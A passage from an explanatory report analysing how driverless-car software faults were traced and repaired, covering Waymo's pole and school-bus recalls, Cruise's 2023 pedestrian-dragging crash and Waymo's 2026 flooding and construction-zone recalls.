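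According to Waymo, all four conditions had to hold together, so either repair alone should have prevented this crash. The map can also protect a car from a pole that perception scores wrongly, and better software can protect it from a pole that the mapmakers overlooked. Waymo did not publish a test of either change on its own.

### Why the companies found these faults quickly

These cases are evidence that engineers can sometimes trace a fault in a complex driving system in a reasonable time. Cruise took two days to find a fault in how its software predicted the movement of a bus, repair it and test the repair. But several things made the search easier than usual.

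Engineers could recreate the conditions of these crashes. The pole stood still and the car had approached it slowly. Cruise could vary the bus's timing and positions in simulation. A second car hit the same towed pickup in almost the same way as the first, which made a temporary sensor glitch an unlikely explanation.

The software also produced intermediate results that a person could read. An engineer can compare the predicted path of a bus with its actual path, and can see that a low damage score for a telephone pole is wrong. An end-to-end model might not provide a predicted path or a damage score.

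One wrong estimate seems to have been the main cause of each crash, though the pole crash also depended on a gap in the map. Other recalls are less specific about the cause. In August 2024, Cruise filed one for unexpected braking that, according to NHTSA, could result from a wrong prediction about a vehicle following closely, from reduced sensor precision when that vehicle was very near, or from a mistaken response to an unrelated risk ahead. The remedy included changes to perception, prediction and planning. When Waymo recalled its software in 2025 after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, it attributed them to how the system had detected the object "or" how it had responded, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls 1,200 driverless vehicles for software update*. Waymo's later recalls, over stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed lanes, also involve behaviour that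 is harder to trace to a single wrong estimate.

Even the three clearer accounts come from the companies themselves, and they describe where the faults were more fully than why they occurred. Each recall report has a field for the cause, and all three list it as "NR", for "not reported". The useful information is in the description of the defect, which for the pole gives the low damage score but not the reason the perception system assigned it.

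NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo eight days before the pole crash, after reports that included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. It closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole recall, the barrier recall and its own analysis of the available data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The closure shows that the regulator was satisfied with the remedies, but it does not independently confirm why the pole got its score.

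In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), Koopman asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. He suspects that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the combination of pulling over and a misleading map exposed the fault. The recall covers systems dating back to 17 March 2022, so the fault may have been present for up to two years before a car hit a pole. Waymo then repaired the fault in about two weeks.

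## San Francisco, October 2023: a Cruise car that misread its own collision

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

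The software's more revealing mistake in this collision came after the impact. It detected that the car had hit something, but it got the position of the impact wrong and chose the car's next move on that basis. When a Cruise car hit a bus in March of that year, the software's main mistake came before the impact.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission.

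### Two impacts and a second movement

The Cruise car and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where the pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below come from Exponent, some of them as compiled in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

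| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise software sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The Cruise car's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
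| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel problem and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The software tracked the pedestrian accurately until the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before that, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, not with each other.

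After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software tracked her only intermittently. The Cruise car eventually braked because it detected something in the space ahead and treated it as a possible person.

Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it would hit her and had more than two seconds left to make that request. Exponent argues more convincingly that most human drivers could not have reacted in time, but it also concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

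### How much the evidence can support

Exponent's engineers inspected the car, went through its recorded data frame by frame and interviewed Cruise staff. But they relied on material from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024), a technology law centre, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its published analysis is heavily redacted. The redactions cover most of the detailed section on the car's behaviour after the impact. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

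Regulators and journalists were also slow to get evidence of the second movement. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before its car hit the pedestrian. Its first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although NHTSA received the full video within hours of a meeting on 3 October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also met Cruise that day, and said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present said they had played the full video over a poor connection, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine whether they had. Nobody from Cruise told the DMV about the dragging at that meeting. Cruise gave the DMV a copy of the full video ten days later, and the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October.

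### Where the software placed the pedestrian

After the bumper touched the pedestrian, Cruise's collision detection subsystem registered a collision. To work out which side of the car had been hit, it looked up the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the car's body blocked most of the lidar sensors' view of her, and they could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane.

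The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. If it had classified the impact as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Instead, the car pulled over at the edge of the road, a milder response called an "outermost lane stop". Exponent identifies the misclassification as the root cause of this second movement.

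The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move even for this milder response. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the place where the car had stopped. A correct label would probably have prevented the dragging, even though the car had misidentified which side was hit. Koopman objects that map errors are inevitable and that a car's behaviour after a collision should not depend on the map being correct.

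The software needed a better estimate of the pedestrian's position. Exponent rejects the explanation that the car drove on because the software did not know it had hit a person. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, the industry's term for people outside vehicles. It would therefore have chosen the same response if it had identified her correctly but still placed her beside the car. In Tempe, by contrast, a stable pedestrian label would probably have prevented the crash.

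Cameras might have helped with that. The wide-angle camera on the car's left side had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Better leg detection alone might not have been enough, because the legs stuck out on the left and the software could have taken them as further evidence of a person beside the car. It also needed to infer that the rest of her body was underneath.

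### Clearing the lane or staying put

A car may have reason to move after a collision, because if it stops in a traffic lane, another vehicle may hit it or it may delay an ambulance. Cruise designed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the name does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over, but he offers no direct evidence.

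Whether the car should move after a collision depends on how likely it is, given what the car has detected, that someone is underneath. Suppose that driving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane for several minutes. Ignoring other harms, moving is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but no plausible estimate of that chance would be so low just after a car has run over something that may be a person.

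The software classified the location of the impact as front, rear, left or right. As far as the published text shows, it did not account for how reliable that classification was. Once it had registered a side impact, the possibility that someone was under the car no longer affected what the car did next.

A rule to stay put after any collision with a vulnerable road user would have prevented the dragging, even though the perceived location was wrong. The software already treated the object as one, so the rule would have applied. Under this rule, the car would also block a lane after a cyclist had merely brushed its mirror, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is moving without knowing where an injured person is.

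Cruise's notes from the morning after the crash contain another explanation. Before the meeting with NHTSA, a Cruise director proposed to explain that remote-assistance staff had characterised the event as a "minor collision", after which the car was allowed to pull over. Their judgement cannot have caused the movement, because the car set off 0.05 seconds after stopping, and one of the remote staff recalled that it was already pulling over when they connected. Cruise later told regulators that the car had made the decision on its own.

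### No check for a person under the car

The car had recorded several warning signs before it moved again. It had tracked a pedestrian for more than 35 seconds, then lost track of her a few metres away. It had hit an object that it was programmed to treat as a person, and running over her had activated the anti-lock brakes. The software had no check that combined these signs and kept the car from moving. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath.

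This check could test whether a pedestrian who was nearby before the impact was now unaccounted for, so the software would not need to recognise a body under the car. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers discussed a different remedy, a quick software fix to improve detection of people under and around the car. They also asked whether the fleet should stop driving until the fix was ready. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, and its chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify stopping.

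A check that Cruise had designed for another purpose finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body interfered with the movement of the wheels, and the software detected that the left rear wheel's rotation did not match the others. According to a passage from Quinn Emanuel's report quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars*, the software diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car could otherwise have travelled up to 100 feet. The diagnosis was wrong, but the check still shortened the dragging because it responded to an unexplained wheel signal by stopping the car.

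Cruise could also have required a human to approve the movement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have avoided the dragging entirely. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, so they could have started assessing the scene soon afterwards. One operator reportedly saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to verify these accounts.

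It is less certain that those staff would have kept the car still. Their first video clip showed only the collision, and Cruise initially recorded the crash as minor based on their description. Requiring a remote operator's approval before the car moved would therefore have been a weaker safeguard than requiring the car to stay put until someone at the scene had checked underneath it. Emergency responders arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked for the car to remain in place.

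### A safe default when perception is uncertain

A safe default is the action a system takes when it lacks the facts to justify a riskier one. Cruise's software already had some. It braked for occupied space without identifying what was there, and after a collision it treated an unidentified object as a person. But it had no equally cautious default for the object's position. When its track of the object was unreliable, the software still used it and chose the response for a side impact.

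A developer can add a safe default without first solving the perception problem that makes it necessary. Cruise could have programmed the car to stay still whenever it had hit something that might be a person and could not confirm that the person was clear of the car. Better perception would then have reduced unnecessary stops, but the person's safety would not have depended on it.

Staying still after a collision can be dangerous. A car that has been hit on a railway crossing or is on fire next to a building may need to move. The developer has to decide in advance which dangers justify moving, and how certain the system must be that nobody is underneath. Clearing an ordinary city lane would rarely justify moving after a collision with a pedestrian.

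### What the recall changed

On 2 November 2023, Cruise submitted a recall covering 950 automated driving systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a wrong response to a collision. The collision detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should remain stationary, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the subsystem and said that with the new software the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It had already installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on its driverless cars before they returned to the road.

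Exponent had found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The recall does not necessarily contradict this, because the subsystem may have run as its engineers intended but had a design that could not handle a person in this position. As in Cruise's bus recall, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) gives no cause for the defect. NHTSA's summary of the case quotes Cruise's description of the defect.

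After reviewing driving data and running simulations for about three weeks, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total when this one happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be about 40 percent at a rate of one in 10 million miles, and about 5 percent at one in 100 million. A single collision is not enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher rate better. Even at the lower rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would average about one such collision a year.

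The recall does not show whether Cruise improved the car's perception or made the car behave more cautiously when its perception was uncertain. The same subsystem located the impact and chose the response, so an update to it could have done either. The report mentions no changes to the cameras, the general tracking of pedestrians or the map, so Cruise probably did not make broad repairs to perception, but it may have improved how the subsystem located an impact.

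Engineers could distinguish these possibilities by rerunning the collision in simulation with the pedestrian's track missing or deliberately wrong. The car would still pull over in some of those runs if Cruise had only improved the location estimate, but would remain stationary in all of them if Cruise had added a safe default. Cruise reported only that the updated car would have remained stationary in the original event.

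## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025–2026: one violation with several causes

In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop and stay stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that folds out from the driver's side. In the school year that began in August 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed such buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia. Typically, the car slowed or stopped and then drove on while the sign was still out.

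These violations look much the same on video but had several causes. Waymo said that a car in Atlanta could not see the bus's signals. Waymo later recalled its software because a new way of predicting other vehicles' movements had conflicted with an older feature for avoiding them. In January 2026, a car in Austin stopped correctly and requested a human's help to check whether the signals were on, but the human gave the wrong answer.

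### The bus in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove off along its left side. On the way, it passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children in the driver's view, and then the extended stop arm. Students were getting off nearby.

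NHTSA learned of the event from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign (O'Kane, 2025, *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*). This is plausible for the start of the manoeuvre, because a school bus's red lights face forwards and backwards and its stop arm is on the left, so a car on the right may not have a clear view of either. If Waymo is right, this was a misperception, and the car went around the bus as it would any large vehicle in its way.

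The explanation is weaker for what the car did next. Once it had turned across the front of the bus, its sensors presumably had a view of the front lights and then of the stop arm. By then, stopping would have left the car where children might cross, so the right action isn't obvious.

A safe default could have helped earlier. If a school bus is stopped with its crossing arm out and children are stepping off, the software could treat the signals as on even when it cannot detect them. Waymo's explanation does not make clear whether the software had detected the arm or the children.

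### A new prediction method and an older feature

Waymo gave a different explanation when it recalled its software in December. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, does not mention a blocked view. The field for the cause is empty, but the description of the defect is unusually specific.

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This feature was already in the software when Waymo produced a new release on 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car could pass a school bus through the following steps:

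1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for a school bus with its signals on.
2. The new method predicts what the bus, or another priority vehicle nearby, intends to do.
3. The software uses this prediction to determine that the car may be in that vehicle's way.
4. The older feature makes the car move on to clear the way.
5. The car passes the bus while its lights are still flashing or its stop arm is still out.

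Waymo did not say what the new method predicted about the buses. As an invented example, suppose the feature makes the car move when the software estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a bus is about to pull out into the car's path. If the old method estimated 40 percent for a bus with its stop arm out and the new method estimates 60 percent, the car now drives on where it used to stay stopped, even though nobody changed the feature itself.

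An engineer could examine each part separately and find nothing wrong. Making way is useful when the car is blocking a city bus that is trying to leave a stop. The new prediction method may have been more accurate than the old one for traffic in general. It may even have been right about the school bus, since the driver does intend to move off once the children are on board. But the law requires the car to stay stopped whatever the bus driver intends.

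A counterfactual test would show the interaction but would not identify one part as the cause. The bottom row of this table follows from Waymo's account, and the top row is an inference from that account.

| Feature for making way | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Car stays | Car stays |
| On | Car stays | Car sometimes drives on |

Either restoring the old method or switching off the feature would remove this fault, so an engineer who tried only one might conclude that the part they had changed was defective. In the Apollo bug that Zheng and colleagues traced, by contrast, the prediction was plainly false, and correcting one filter fixed it.

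The fault was a regression, like the one that apparently caused the Cruise bus crash. Developers look for regressions by rerunning old scenarios with the complete new software before release. To catch this one, Waymo would have needed a scenario in which a school bus kept its signals on long enough for the new method to affect the car's decision. Waymo does not explain in the recall report why its testing missed the fault.

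### What Waymo changed

Waymo repaired the fault with new software that no longer puts the need to avoid impeding another vehicle ahead of staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. One would expect this kind of repair for a fault in how the software prioritized competing factors.

A rule that the car must always wait for the bus has an advantage over restoring the old prediction method, because it should still work when Waymo next changes its predictions. The car would wait whether the software estimated a 40 or a 60 percent chance that the bus was about to move.

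The fault can also be described as a missing check, because Waymo's onboard layer for blocking unlawful paths did not stop the car in these cases. Waymo's recall report does not mention this layer, which may not have checked for school-bus signals or may have checked for them and still allowed the path.

The new priority helps only if the software detects that the signals are on. If Waymo was right about the Atlanta car's view, the change would not have stopped that car when it first drove off. The update also contained "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo did not describe these, so an improvement after the update would not prove that the new priority was responsible.

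### From the first known event to the recall

Waymo gives these dates in its report to NHTSA.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and drives on too early, the first known event |
| 25 September | Earliest of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
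| October | Engineers investigate an increase in such events and find the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a hotfix |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the hotfix |
| 14 November | Latest of the 12 citations |
| 17 November | All 3,067 affected systems have the hotfix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo submits the recall report |

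A hotfix is a software change released outside the normal schedule, and Waymo does not say whether this one involved retraining a network. Waymo started installing it 44 days after the first known event, on 22 September. It had started installing fixes nine days after the towed-truck crash and eight days after the pole crash. Those crashes were obvious at once, whereas Waymo linked the September event to this fault only later. An interaction between two apparently sound parts may also take longer to find than a wrong damage score.

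The first known event has the same date as the Atlanta event, but Waymo's report does not name the city, and the descriptions differ. Waymo writes that a car slowed to 5 mph and that its own field monitoring found the event. NHTSA writes that a car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus, and NHTSA learned of it from the media. If these were one event, Waymo has given two explanations for it that are hard to reconcile, because the recalled fault begins with a car that is already yielding to a school bus.

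The recalled fault probably does not explain every violation up to November. Waymo's engineers were investigating an *increase* in the rate at which cars passed school buses, which implies that some cars had done so before. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the city's schools had counted six incidents since May, more than three months before the August release. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported that the school district had videos of violations going back to the first week of classes in August. Waymo did not deploy the new release broadly until mid-September, so a car that passed a bus before then was probably running older software, which did not have the fault.

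The Austin district had documented 19 violations by late November, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. These figures do not show how many violations had another cause, because a violation does not always lead to a citation, and the first known event did not lead to one.

### Keeping the cars on the road

The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving when students usually travel to and from school. On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a suitable software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

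Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. It also reported that the fault had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district described a car that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". Some of the district's frustration may reflect the gradual installation of the updates, since some cars were still running the old software until 17 November.

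The claim about human drivers is hard to check. Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles that passed its buses, and only 24 of them had gone to Waymo by mid-January 2026. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98 percent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with those people is unfair in one respect, because its whole fleet counts as a single repeat offender. But one software fault can make every car in the fleet repeat the same mistake, which is a real difference from human drivers.

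A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a stopped school bus. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*).

### Violations after the fix

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the whole fleet had received the hotfix. FOX 7 Austin lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. (13 December was a Saturday, so that date may be wrong.) By the middle of January, the Austin district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's count had risen to nine.

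Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, replied that improvement is easier when performance starts far below what is needed, and that the incidents had not stopped. Both statements can be true, since the update may have fixed the fault it targeted without affecting violations that had another cause.

By then, Waymo probably suspected that perception was part of the remaining problem, although it did not say so. It had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" of school buses, and was reviewing the results. That data could help engineers improve how the software recognises a bus's signals, but it would be of little use against the fault covered by the recall, where the car had already stopped for the bus.

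The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* attributes the violations more broadly to Waymo's attempt to make its cars drive more assertively and to the cars picking up dangerous human habits. This fits what a bystander would see, but in the recalled fault, the car drove on to get out of another vehicle's way, which is closer to yielding at the wrong time than to driving assertively. The explanation may apply to some of the later violations, but confirming that would require the cars' internal records.

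### The wrong answer from remote assistance

The best-documented of the later violations happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The NTSB describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary page released in March.

A school bus had stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the other westbound lane.

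The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a human gives a driverless car information or advice from a distance. While the car waited, another vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

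It seems clear that the agent's wrong answer was the immediate cause, because the car had stopped correctly and drove on after receiving it. The NTSB does not explain why the agent gave that answer. The agent may have had a poor view of the lights, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

The agent's mistake only partly explains the violation, because the car needed the agent's help in the first place. Its software's confidence was apparently too low for it to decide alone, even in clear daylight with two stop arms out. That is a weakness in perception, which is consistent with Waymo's decision to collect data on bus lights.

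How the system used the answer matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car's sensors indicate a 90 percent chance that the signals are on, and that agents answer this question correctly 95 percent of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are on in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 45 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 95 of those. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, almost a third, are wrong.

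If the software treats a "No" as final, it ignores its own sensor data. A safer design would combine the agent's answer with that data, and keep the car still or ask a second agent when they disagree. Waiting is safer because a wrong "No" can send the car past children who are crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only delays it briefly. The NTSB does not say how sure the car was or how Waymo's software weighs an agent's reply, so it isn't known whether such a check existed and failed.

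The agent had just told the car that the school bus had no active signals. If the software accepted that answer, the recall remedy could not have prevented this violation, because it makes the car stay stopped only for a school bus with active signals.

In its letter of 3 December, almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses and what criteria the car or the remote agent used to decide that the car could proceed.

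The NTSB has not named a probable cause. It is also examining the other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and it intends to issue safety recommendations. Its investigation was still open in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post summarising NHTSA's documents and the news coverage. If the NTSB finds that the agent's answer was the probable cause, engineers will still need to find out why the car needed that answer and why it relied on it.

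### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all affected cars had the fix. NHTSA will use the query to assess the remedy and try to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports" (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

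The school districts' figures suggest that only about a fifth of the known violations happened after the fix, rather than a majority. At least four of Austin's 24 violations came after it. Atlanta had counted nine by January 2026, but it had already reported six of those by early December.

NHTSA must therefore have counted many incidents that the districts had not reported by January. Some probably happened later in the school year. Others may have come from Waymo's own monitoring, since NHTSA had asked for every incident Waymo knew of, whether or not the police had issued a citation. NHTSA's definition of the behaviour also included passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA marked the total count as confidential, so outsiders cannot check any of this.

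Even with the total, finding that most incidents came after the fix would not prove that it had no effect. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six school months after it. Then 60 percent came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 10 to 5. If the fleet had grown in that time, the rate per mile would have fallen further. But the fix would still have failed to prevent 30 incidents, and NHTSA is right to ask what caused the incidents that came after it.

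Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This and NHTSA's statement can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. That timing would suggest that some further change worked after the hotfix had proved insufficient.

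Citations are an incomplete measure. In Austin, a citation requires a camera on the bus to record the car, a contractor to select the video and the district's police to confirm the violation. The summer school closure also removes many of the opportunities for a violation between March and November.

### Records that could separate the causes

In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the evidence an engineer would need to find the cause. For each incident, it requested video alongside the car's planned path and the paths the software had predicted for other road users, and a short explanation of the car's decision. If the video did not explain the behaviour, Waymo was to add views of the output from the car's perception and planning software.

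With these records, investigators could tell which explanation fits each incident. If the software had listed the bus's signals as off or unknown, as Waymo's account of Atlanta implies, they would look first for a perception fault. If it had listed the signals as on and also concluded that the car was blocking the bus, the incident would match the recall. If that happened after 17 November, the change of priority had either failed or did not cover the situation. For a case like that of 12 January, investigators would also need the remote agent's video and the time of the reply. NHTSA has asked for any video of remote assistance.

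In the letter, NHTSA also asked which software version each car was running at the time. With that and the number of school buses each car had encountered, the agency could calculate violation rates for the software before August 2025, the faulty release and the versions after the hotfix. If the rate for the latest versions were close to the rate before August, the hotfix would have fixed the regression but left an older problem in place.

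## Waymo on flooded roads, in closed lanes and at police-directed junctions, 2026

After the school-bus recall, Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. In April, one of its cars detected floodwater and kept driving. In April and May, cars entered freeway lanes closed for construction, and they did so again in the autumn, after Waymo had updated their software. Another car stopped for a police officer's signal, then set off again after passing traffic hid the officer. Waymo traced the error with the police signal to a fairly specific gap in the software. For the construction zones, it named two possible faults and addressed both in one update, so outsiders can't tell which one caused the problem.

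| Recall | Filed in 2026 | Systems | Behaviour | Remedy by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | May | 3,791 | Slows for floodwater on a faster road but doesn't stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; no final remedy announced in the May report |
| 26E035 | June | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones at speed | New software in all affected cars by 29 June |
| 26E086 | 19 November | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes and keeps driving | No freeway service; software in development |
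| 26E087 | 19 November | 4,488 | Drives on while an officer's stop signal still applies | New software in all affected cars by 6 November |

### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo says the defect is that a car may slow but not stop after detecting such water on a higher-speed road.

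The car detected the water and slowed down, so the fault seems to lie in the choice of reaction. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, but it doesn't make deep water passable. The word "potentially" complicates this, because a car's sensors mostly measure the surface of floodwater and not the road beneath it, so the software has to estimate whether the car can get through. Waymo doesn't report the probability the software assigned to the water being impassable.

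Suppose the software stops the car when

chance that the water is impassable × harm of entering it > harm of stopping

and that entering impassable water has a harm of 100. On a quiet street, an unnecessary stop might have a harm of 10. On a faster road it might be 30, because another vehicle could hit the stopped car from behind. The car then stops on the quiet street if the chance is above 10 percent, but on the faster road only if it is above 30 percent. With an estimate of 20 percent, it would stop on the first road and merely slow down on the second. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same detection could lead to different behaviour at different speeds.

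If the water was plainly too deep, an estimate of 20 percent would be a perception fault. If 20 percent was a fair estimate, the threshold for the faster road was too high, which would be a fault in how the software weighed competing factors. The software may also have made no such comparison and had a rule to stop for floodwater only on slower roads, which would be a missing check.

Waymo limited the recall to higher-speed roads, which suggests that the threshold or the rule depended on speed. But speed also makes perception harder. Braking gently at 3 m/s², a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph and about 21 metres from 25 mph, so the software has to assess the water from much further away on the faster road.

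Engineers could probably tell from the car's log whether its perception or its response failed. As the car approached the water and slowed, its view should have improved and its stopping distance should have shortened. If the software's estimated probability that the water was too deep rose to near certainty and the car still drove on, the response was at fault. If the estimate stayed low until the car was in the water, engineers would need to improve how the software judges depth.

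Waymo restricted its service on the day of the event, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. NHTSA replied on 11 May that Waymo still had to describe the actual remedy in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

Waymo's cars still drove into flooded areas despite the restrictions. Later in May, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of this and extreme weather (SFist, 2026). Either the restrictions had missed some faster roads that flooded, or cars had also entered water on slower streets. If they had entered water on slower streets, the fault would be wider than the recall describes.

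### Ramp signs in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

Waymo was also reviewing a problem on freeways. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April had driven past signs for planned ramp closures into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes and entered active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could identify and address the "root causes".

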